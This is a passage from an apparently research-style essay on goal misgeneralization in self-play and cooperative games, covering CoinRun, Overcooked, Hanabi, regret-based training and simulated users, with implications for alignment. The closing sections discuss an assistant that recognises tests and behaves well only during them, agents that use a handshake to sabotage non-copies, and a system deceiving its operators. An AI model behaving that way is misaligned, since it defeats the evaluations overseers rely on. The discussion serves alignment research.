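| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
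| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The second result shows that inefficient behaviour can still count as goal-directed, so a low score with a stranger in a cooperative game doesn't prove that the agent has no goal. Orseau and colleagues also note that a simple rule better explains the behaviour of the triangle in the third row, although one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls". But avoiding walls was not among the four goals they considered, so how much better the rule explains the behaviour depends partly on their list.

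The answer also depends on what beliefs we allow the agent to have. Suppose that a robot trained in self-play meets ten strangers, each equally likely to swerve left or right, and swerves left every time. Three explanations give the following probabilities, if left and right are equally likely in advance:

- The robot follows a fixed rule, either "always left" or "always right". The chance of ten lefts is 1/2.
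- It wants to avoid crashes and knows that strangers are equally likely to go either way. It has no reason to prefer a side, so if it picks at random each time the chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001.
- It wants to avoid crashes and is convinced that everybody swerves to one particular side. The chance is again 1/2.

The fixed rule and the false belief explain the behaviour equally well. In Orseau and colleagues' general framework, an agent can have an imperfect model of its environment and improve it with experience. If the robot kept swerving left after many crashes, a belief that improved with experience would explain this poorly. The remaining explanations would be a fixed rule and a belief that no evidence could change, which predict the same moves.

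The formula that Langosco and colleagues call a popular choice makes no allowance for false beliefs, because it rates a path by the reward the agent collects. An agent that wants points but misreads hints would then appear to pursue points poorly. If we do allow for false beliefs, their formal definition could cover an agent whose most likely goal is the intended one, since it requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Their informal description excludes such an agent, because it requires the agent to appear to optimize a different reward. The verdicts for Hanabi and Overcooked are therefore doubtful.

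"Follow the most meaningful label" is not a very convincing rival goal for language models, although it seems substantial and fits one game perfectly. In that game, from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, players can coordinate on a lever that pays 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. All six programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for this game chose the arrow. But in another game with the same kind of conflict, only three of its six programs followed the labels.

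### Whether the choice of partners is part of the specification

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; the design objective, which they use to build the system; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives is misspecification, while a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization.

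We can state the design objective of self-play in two ways. If it is the score of the game, the objective is correct and training only lacks other partners. If it is the policy's expected score with a copy of itself, J(π, π), then designers who want a high score with strangers have chosen the wrong objective.

Formal definitions mostly support the first reading. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as an objective, a procedure for sampling training situations, and a learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues treat the training data as a separate input to the scoring function. Under both definitions, partners would be part of the data, and every reward in the data is correct. But Shah and colleagues also say that a score is misspecified if the behaviour that maximizes it is undesirable, which is true of self-play in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues use "self-play objective"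 to mean the whole team's expected score, which fits the second reading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the distinction even less clear by saying that misspecification is often due to underspecification.

Each reading has an awkward consequence. If the choice of training situations is always part of the specification, then CoinRun was misspecified too, because its designers decided where to put the coin, and hardly any failures would count as goal misgeneralization. If the choice is never part of the specification, then the objective in the lever game was correct even though perfect training on it makes agents reject the only lever that strangers can agree on. Self-play is also unusual because each agent supplies its own partners, rather than the designers picking them one by one, so playing more games never brings in a stranger.

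It seems more useful to ask whether the behaviour the designers wanted could have scored as well in training as any other. This is close to what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. Training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. They prove that if training can return any agent that is optimal in those situations, and pursuing the other goal leads to very bad results outside them, that agent may pursue the other goal in new situations.

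CoinRun passes this test, because an agent that pursued the coin would have scored just as well. The lever game fails it, because the choice that works with strangers earns 0.9 in training and the others earn 1. Hanabi is closer to CoinRun, since agents that cooperate well with strangers score about as well in self-play as agents that don't. But Cui and colleagues cite Hanabi as a game with little overlap between good self-play policies and policies suited to coordination, so training is unlikely to find a suitable one by chance. In Overcooked, Coordination Ring passes the test, but Counter Circuit may not, because passing onions across the counter scores higher in self-play.

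A lack of varied partners is therefore best treated as a specification fault when it makes the wrong behaviour score higher than the right behaviour, and as a coverage gap when it lets both score equally well. This is a compromise between the definitions, but researchers can measure the difference.

Designers would still have to say which strangers they mean. The best lever depends on whether the strangers are existing self-play agents or agents that also prepare for strangers, so "a high score with strangers" describes at least two objectives. Stating the aim correctly is not always enough, since many of the language models relied on arbitrary codes despite their prompts. But a prompt is not training feedback, so this failure does not show whether the models' training was correctly specified.

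### How an experiment could decide a case

Coordination Ring would be a good place to test these explanations because each player's walking direction is easy to see. Researchers could train several agents in self-play and pair them with scripted partners that walk clockwise, walk anticlockwise, move slowly or stand still for a while. They should first check that an agent that prefers to walk clockwise plays well with an unfamiliar clockwise partner. If it plays badly, the problem is more than a clash of conventions.

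The next step would be to tune each agent briefly with an anticlockwise partner and count the games it needs to reach a good score. An untrained network would learn with the same partner for comparison. If the counts are N_tune and N_scratch, a small value of

$$\frac{N_{\text{tune}}}{N_{\text{scratch}}}$$

would mean that the agent was capable of the intended goal in Shah and colleagues' sense. Without the untrained network for comparison, a large count would be as hard to interpret as the millions of interactions in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*.

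Some of the agents could instead learn only to predict the new partner's moves, without any reward. If their scores recovered, that would be strong evidence that a false expectation caused the failure. The test is imperfect because in an ordinary network the same connections may affect both predictions and choices.

Researchers would also need to measure what the agent expects before and after tuning. Zhang and colleagues have a simple method for agents that predict the next state of the game. They compare the partner's current position with the position the agent predicts for the partner, given the agent's own next move. The difference is the move the agent expects from its partner.

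Ordinary self-play agents make no such prediction, so researchers would have to train a probe, a simple classifier used to detect information in a network's internal activity. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) uses linear probes to look for information about a partner's traits, such as speed or competence, in the memory of Overcooked agents. It also tests whether agents update this information when the partner changes mid-game. One of its comparison agents trained with a single fixed partner, which is close to self-play.

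Probe results should be compared with what the agent does, because a probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the information. Suppose the partner walks counterclockwise. If the agent expects it to walk clockwise and collides with it, a false belief is a good explanation. If the agent correctly expects counterclockwise and still blocks the path, a false belief about the partner's next move cannot be the explanation.

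Finally, the researchers should look for one outcome that the agent pursues with every stranger. To avoid inventing a goal to fit the results, they should write down the candidates beforehand and give each its own reward R′. For an agent π and strangers σ₁, σ₂ and so on, they could calculate

$$C(R')=\min_k\frac{J_{R'}(\pi,\sigma_k)-J_{R'}(\pi_{\text{rand}},\sigma_k)}{\max_{\pi'}J_{R'}(\pi',\sigma_k)-J_{R'}(\pi_{\text{rand}},\sigma_k)}$$

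where π_rand moves at random. A value near 1 means that the agent does almost as well as possible on R′ with every stranger. A value near 0 means that with at least one of them it does little better than chance. The tests should include situations where the usual moves no longer produce the candidate outcome. For example, the researchers could put a finished soup one step away in the anticlockwise direction. An agent that wants to deliver soup should turn round and take it, while an agent with a fixed habit would set off clockwise as usual.

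| Does brief tuning restore the score? | What the agent expects of its partner | What it does with strangers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The wrong move, until tuning corrects it | Pursues the intended goal when the partner allows it | False belief about the partner |
| Yes | The right move | Pursues the same rival outcome by different means | Goal misgeneralization |
| Yes | The right move, or nothing in particular | Repeats the same moves whatever they lead to | Fixed habit |
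| No | Any of these | Achieves nothing consistently | Loss of competence |

Real agents may well show a mix of these patterns. In familiar kitchens, a false belief or a fixed habit seems most likely, given the planner's recovery and the way people learned to work around Overcooked agents. But no result could settle whether the training feedback was correct, because that depends on what the designers wanted. They would have to record before training which partners the agent should be able to work with.

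## What kind of training variety helps, and what carries over to alignment

In the standard examples of goal misgeneralization, adding a few well-chosen situations to training was often enough to prevent it, while a lot of other variety made little difference. Conventions add another difficulty, because no situation prepared in advance can show which of several equally good conventions a future partner will use.

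### How much variety is enough

CoinRun already gave the agent a new level for every attempt, but the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed it in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level reached it more often than that. They had not learned to ignore the coin completely, so the extra levels may have strengthened a weak tendency to seek it rather than created a new one.

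In another of their games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region with each experiment. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese and so loses little reward. In CoinRun, an agent with the wrong goal is more clearly penalized when the coin is in the middle of the level.

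Shah and colleagues got a similar result by making episodes longer. Their agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone had trained on 25-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes collected few unnecessary shields and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after about 25 steps, so a longer episode includes a period when shields are available but useless. Training on many more short episodes would have supplied more data but few such periods.

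These experiments, all from 2022, used small agents in simple games, and the researchers knew which situation was missing from training. Sometimes the agent creates the missing situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns rewards by cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. At first the agent cut so few trees that cutting faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly all of them, and it took a long time to learn to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent permanently destroyed the forest.

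Variety can also slow learning. *Facts in Stats* (2025) changed the number of sentence patterns in which a language model met each fact during training. The most varied data gave the best results only when training was long enough, and moderate variety was best when training was short. Adding variety late did not always work. When a model had first been trained on data with little variety, retraining only its last layer on more varied data did not restore its ability to generalize.

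### A few observations of the right group

For conventions, a little information about the partners can be worth more than a lot of practice. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, let an agent train in simulation but also gave it a few recorded moves from the group it would later join. In effect, each agent i tries to maximize

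$$J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

The first term is the ordinary self-play reward. The second increases with the probability that the agent's policy gives to the actions a that group members took in the recorded situations s, and λ sets the weight of this term.

One of their games has ten drivers on a grid, who earn 1 point for reaching a destination and lose 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and a driver from one kind of group did badly in the other. Twenty recorded moves, two for each driver, were enough to steer training to the correct side. An agent that learned only by copying those moves could not drive well, because they contained too little information to teach driving. Self-play could teach driving without the recordings, which were needed only for one bit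 of information, the side to drive on.

In another game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. This allows at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. A speaker could learn the group's code just by copying, because it needs only one symbol for each landmark. A listener also has to navigate to the landmark, and copying alone failed badly until Lerer and Peysakhovich combined it with self-play.

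Observations can even lead to a convention that self-play would not find. In a version of the Stag Hunt, each player earns 1 point for reaching a plant, or both earn 5 for reaching a stag at the same time. Hunting gains a player nothing until the partner has learned to hunt too, and none of the ordinary self-play runs ended with players hunting together. When training included a moderate number of observations of hunters, players often learned to hunt together. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to create those hunters by temporarily changing the rewards.

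The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention and that its members are responding to each other as well as they can. It therefore suits an agent joining existing traffic better than one starting a new task with a stranger. The agent learns only one group's convention, so it would need new observations and new training to join a different group.

### Choosing situations by regret

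In CoinRun, the researchers knew to move the coin because they already suspected which rival goal the agent had learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to find distinguishing situations without knowing the rival goal. It uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score in a given situation. If V is the expected score under the intended goal R, the regret of policy π in level θ is

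$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level has high regret there, because it could have taken the coin. An adversary that looks for levels with high regret should therefore find levels where an agent pursuing the wrong goal does badly.

The formal definitions compare the intended goal with a rival goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy best for the rival goal is also best for the intended one. It is C-distinguishing if some policy best for the rival goal loses more than C on the intended one. A share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

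Ordinary training aims for a high average score on a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that training may return any policy within ε of the best average. A policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average training loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can return any such policy, including one that loses more than βC in deployment. For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, training can return a policy that loses more than 0.45 in deployment.

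This proves that ordinary training can go wrong, but not that it will. The result for regret is stronger. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε therefore falls at most ε short of optimal on any mixture of the levels, including the one in deployment.

The researchers compared this approach with random selection in three maze games. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, while the third has keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

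With random selection, agents in the corner and keys games reliably learned the intended goal only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in the corner and keys games.

Regret-based selection generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, every version worked when these levels made up 1% of the total. The simplest version saved and reused randomly generated levels on which the agent had high regret. A more advanced version also made small changes to those levels. When the researchers gave it the true best score for each level, it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

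In practice, the best possible score is seldom known. The alternative was to estimate it with the highest score the agent had ever reached in that level, which failed in the keys game. Distinguishing levels there had ten keys and only three chests, and agents rarely scored high on them by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, which made the agent's regret look small, so the adversary selected those levels too rarely. The more advanced version did worse than random selection in this case.

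An adversary also can't select levels it has no way to reach. When training contained no distinguishing levels, replaying old levels could not help. Editing levels did prevent misgeneralization, but only if the edits could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. The method also requires the reward to be correct in these unusual situations, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

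The researchers expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding the levels where an agent goes wrong. That seems reasonable for mazes but is less clear for conventions, where it is easy to find a partner with whom the agent fails and hard to know what the agent should have done.

### Equally good conventions

We can apply the regret method to partners by treating the partner as part of the level. The adversary would then pair an agent that always walks clockwise with partners who walk anticlockwise, which is a useful addition to self-play. But the strong guarantee depends on the agent seeing which level it is in, and it can't see a partner's convention at the start.

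In the example of the robots that must swerve left or right, a robot that swerves left with probability p has regret 1 − p with a partner that always swerves left and p with one that always swerves right. The larger of these is at least ½ for every p. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* adjusts its guarantee for hidden information by allowing for the regret that no policy can avoid. Here that allowance is so large that choosing at random satisfies the guarantee.

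Nor does regret lead to the safe choice in the lever game. Suppose that the partner may be any of ten fixed agents, each of which always pulls a different lever. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret makes its regret equal with all ten. If it pulls the 0.9 lever with probability s, this requires

$$1-\frac{1-s}{9}=0.9\,(1-s)$$

so s = 1/91, or about 1%. The calculation is not from the study, but it agrees with the earlier result that fixed strangers do not teach an agent to pull the safe lever.

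More data about the game cannot solve this problem. Sriraman and colleagues note, in a workshop version of a study described below, that two conventions can earn the same score in self-play and still be incompatible. In that case, the rules and rewards give no reason to prefer either one.

This differs from a case where the designers left their intention out of the data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted lines, they could have made that clear by including red lines in training. With a convention, the designers may not know which behavior is right themselves, because it depends on people they have not met.

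### Working out what the partner is doing

If the agent has time to watch its partner, training can teach it to work out the convention during the game. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a two-round game with ten equally good levers, where each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. The agent trained with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever, and then played with partners that together covered all ten levers.

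After ordinary training, the agent averaged 1.2 points with its training partners, because it guessed the right lever one time in five in the first round and copied the partner in the second. With the wider set of partners, it averaged 0.6. It scored 1.2 with the five it knew and nothing with the others, because it had not learned to copy whatever the partner did.

Hammond and colleagues then shuffled the agent's labels for the levers during training, so that five partners looked like ten. The agent now averaged 1.1 in both settings, because it guessed correctly one time in ten in the first round and always matched its partner in the second. Shuffling lowered its score by 0.1 with the partners whose habits it would otherwise have learned, but it taught the agent a rule that worked with all of them.

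The same idea helped in Hanabi. With six SAD agents as training partners, shuffling the colours raised the average score with other SAD agents from 13.09 to 15.40. But the new agents did worse with off-belief agents, which have been told the colour of about 65% of the cards they play. The new agents gave fewer colour hints because their training partners had responded to these hints in so many ways, and so they withheld information that off-belief agents would have used well.

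An agent that always follows its partner has another weakness. If the partner also waits to follow, neither of them commits to anything. And if the partner starts with a poor convention but could easily switch to a better one, a follower never finds out. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents that can also lead:

1. Train agents in self-play and group them into conventions according to how well they score together.
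2. Train a set of adaptable partners, each able to follow some of the conventions but not all.
3. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptable partners.

The final agent cannot tell at first which kind of partner it has. It learns to try a better convention for a few turns and to give way if the partner does not follow. The table compares this agent with fictitious co-play in versions of three games where some conventions are worth more than others. Each figure is an average score relative to a fixed scale for that game.

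| Game | Partner | Fictitious co-play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same action, over 20 turns | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| | Adaptable | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meet at one of six landmarks | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| | Adaptable | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Build an object with shared tools | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| | Adaptable | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay did 10–50% better than the other methods they tested with adaptable partners and 0–5% worse with fixed partners. The loss comes from the time it spends testing the partner. When a partner would only use the worst convention, most other agents adopted it within one to three turns, while ConventionPlay took three to six.

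Leading can help even when all conventions are worth the same. In the 20-turn game with equal rewards, ConventionPlay scored about 86 with adaptable partners, and no other method scored above 72. Leading may help here because one agent needs to stop waiting and choose a convention. Sriraman and colleagues describe the methods as broadly equal when the conventions are equally good, but this game looks like an exception.

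How often each convention appears in training matters too. Self-play runs may find one convention many times and another hardly ever, so an agent trained with partners from all the runs mostly prepares for the common one. In a game designed to produce this imbalance, Sriraman and colleagues gave each convention equal weight and improved scores by up to 40%. Their test partners were also spread evenly over the conventions, and equal weighting would be a poor choice if most real partners used the same one.

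All the partners in these tests were artificial, and the games had only a few conventions. The researchers acknowledge that tasks with many overlapping conventions may be harder. A wrong test move also had little consequence in these games, but an agent in traffic should not briefly take the wrong side of the road to find out whether another driver will adapt.

### Changing the learner

An agent that has no time to watch its partner needs a safe default, such as removing the barrier in Cat and Dog. Training with more partners is one way to look for such a default, but changing how the agent learns can also work. For example, the high-entropy method of Forkel and colleagues gives agents a large bonus for random behaviour during training and needs no extra partners.

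Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) also note in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a setting with no obvious connection to partners can noticeably change how well agents from different runs cooperate. The setting controls how far the learner relies on observed rewards, rather than its own estimates, when it judges an action. A low cross-play score is therefore not always evidence that training needed more partners.

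Changing the learner still cannot supply missing information, such as which way a stranger will swerve. Lerer and Peysakhovich's 20 observations are more useful in that case because they come from the drivers the agent will meet. High entropy is most promising where ordinary training overlooks a good choice that does not depend on labels, as often seems to happen in Hanabi.

### Testing with agents that someone else might have built

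If small settings can affect cooperation, agents built by different people might fail to cooperate even when trained with the same method. Most studies test only agents from separate runs of one program. Wolski and colleagues checked whether such tests overstate how well agents cooperate.

The study trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, a cooperative game intended as an alternative to Hanabi for this kind of test. It used 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as network type, weight initialization and whether the learning rate fell over time. It trained eight agents with each version and discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play.

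Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the first figure (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), so testing separate runs of one program seems a reasonable shortcut for this method and game.

The result is encouraging but covers only one game, one cooperation method and one underlying learning algorithm, as the researchers point out. They also created all the versions themselves by varying a list of known details. Independent teams might interpret a method's description differently or make mistakes missing from that list. Discarding half of the versions was sensible for measuring conventions, but a real partner may come from one of the bad ones.

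The test also could not reveal a habit that every version shared, such as the preference for rank hints among Other-Play agents in Hanabi. Varying the implementation tests something different from varying the kind of partner, so passing one test is weak evidence that an agent would pass the other.

### Assistants that train with simulated users

Many researchers now train conversational agents with a language model that plays the user, because real people are slow and expensive. The simulated user usually doesn't learn, so this isn't strictly self-play. But if an agent trains with only one model, it may learn what works with that model without learning what works with people.

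Simulated users can be less varied than real ones. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), 74% of the words in the opening messages that GPT-4o wrote as a user were unique, compared with 94% for real people. A model trained to write like a user reached almost 95%. Word variety is only a rough measure of how varied users are, because two people can ask for the same thing in different words. The models trained as users were also closer to people in how they spread information over several turns, which probably matters more for an assistant that has to find out what someone wants.

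*MIMESIS* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the choice of simulator matters. It trained a user simulator on human conversations and rewarded it for showing 13 realistic patterns of behaviour at suitable moments. Agents trained with this simulator in eight environments did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and the advantage held with all nine user models used as new test partners.

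This looks like a failure to transfer from one partner to others, though it might also reflect the quality of the training. The researchers found that ordinary language models playing the user can make conversations much easier or harder than they should be, so an agent trained with a more realistic user may just have learned more. The nine test users were also models, and they could share habits that people do not have.

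There is some fairly reassuring evidence from tests with real people. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) trained an agent to find and move objects, with a Gemini model answering its questions about what the user wanted. The agent completed 29 of 50 tasks with the simulated user and 27 with a real one, even though the person's replies averaged 4.3 words and the model's averaged 30.2. The small drop came mainly from tasks in which the person's reply did not fully distinguish the right object from similar ones.

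The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) similarly reports that tests with people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a system for training agents with simulated users, but adds that real users are often vague rather than cooperative. Training with simulated users who always give complete answers would leave a gap much like the one left by guides who are always right, because the agent would have little reason to learn what to do when an answer is unclear.

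None of these results isolates the effect of variety. A better experiment would train one group of assistants with a single simulated user and another with many, keep the amount and difficulty of training the same, and test both groups with people. It would also help to train a third group with many simulated users built from one underlying model, because giving that model different instructions may produce users who talk differently but share the same assumptions.

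A single automatic grader could cause a related problem. If one grader scores all of an assistant's answers, the goals "solve the user's problem" and "write what this grader accepts" may produce the same answers throughout training. Adding graders would help only if they disagree with the first one where it is wrong. If the grader scores wrong answers above correct ones, the problem is misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. This concern about graders is an inference from the games, and the studies of simulated users do not test it.

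### What carries over to alignment

The games suggest that when training conditions are too uniform, several solutions can earn the same score, and developers may not notice that the system has learned the wrong one. Counting training examples does not reveal this problem. Developers need to ask what other behaviour would have scored equally well, and include training situations in which that behaviour does badly.

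The comparison with conventions is quite close for some parts of an assistant's job. Habits that differ between people partly determine whether a short answer means "be brief" or "I am annoyed", and whether "clean up this file" means correcting mistakes or deleting unused parts. An assistant trained with only one kind of user might misread such messages even though it could do what the person wanted.

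But people also have preferences, and treating them as conventions would be a serious mistake. Two drivers do not mind which side of the road they use as long as they use the same one, but a patient who refuses an operation cares which option is chosen. Swapping "operate" and "do not operate" is not a harmless relabelling, because it changes what happens to the patient.

This limits where methods for cooperative games can be applied. ConventionPlay steers its partner towards whatever earns the team more, which is fine when both players share the reward. An assistant that did the same would try to change a person's behaviour based on its own estimate of what is better. If that estimate were wrong, its skill at steering would make matters worse. Lerer and Peysakhovich likewise leave to later work the cases where players' interests partly conflict.

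An assistant that can tell when it is being tested poses another problem. If every situation before deployment contains some clue that it is a test, the goals "behave as intended" and "behave as intended during tests" require the same behaviour in all of them. In the regret study's terms, every available training level is non-distinguishing, so neither random selection nor an adversary can expose the difference. The study notes that such a case may need different assumptions.

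Pairing ordinary self-play agents with strangers reveals their failure at once, but an assistant that can recognise tests might behave well only during them. The closest comparison is with the agents that used a handshake to recognise a copy and sabotaged everyone else. Mixed play helped there by making the handshake unreliable. Developers could similarly make tests harder to distinguish from real use. They control everything an agent sees in a game, but a capable assistant might find clues they had not considered. Langosco and colleagues warn that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal may deceive its operators if that serves the goal. Covering more situations would not rule this out, even if the system behaved well in all of them.

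Where an assistant is unsure what someone wants, it can often ask. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions work by Trinh and colleagues from 2024 on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and consult an expert, at a cost. A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that the agent earns 1 for acting as the person wants and loses L for acting otherwise, that it is right with probability p, and that asking always gives the correct answer but costs k. Asking is better if

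$$k<(1-p)(1+L)$$

If the agent is 95% sure and a mistake earns nothing, it should ask only when the penalty for asking is below 0.05. If a mistake loses 10, it should ask when the penalty is below 0.55. The agent should therefore ask before deleting someone's files even when it is fairly confident, but it usually doesn't need to ask before choosing a font.

The calculation depends on the agent having a sensible value for p. An agent that has only trained with its own convention may be sure that it understands a stranger, in which case it will never ask. Detecting unfamiliar situations may not help, since a hint of "blue" looks the same whoever gives it. Training with partners who mean different things by the same signal can't cover every convention, but it can teach the agent that a familiar signal may have a different meaning, which gives it a reason to ask.

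Asking too often is also a failure. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the computer asked the user for each value before answering. The model handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, it often asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values. Every example had included a question, so none showed a case where the right response was to answer without asking.
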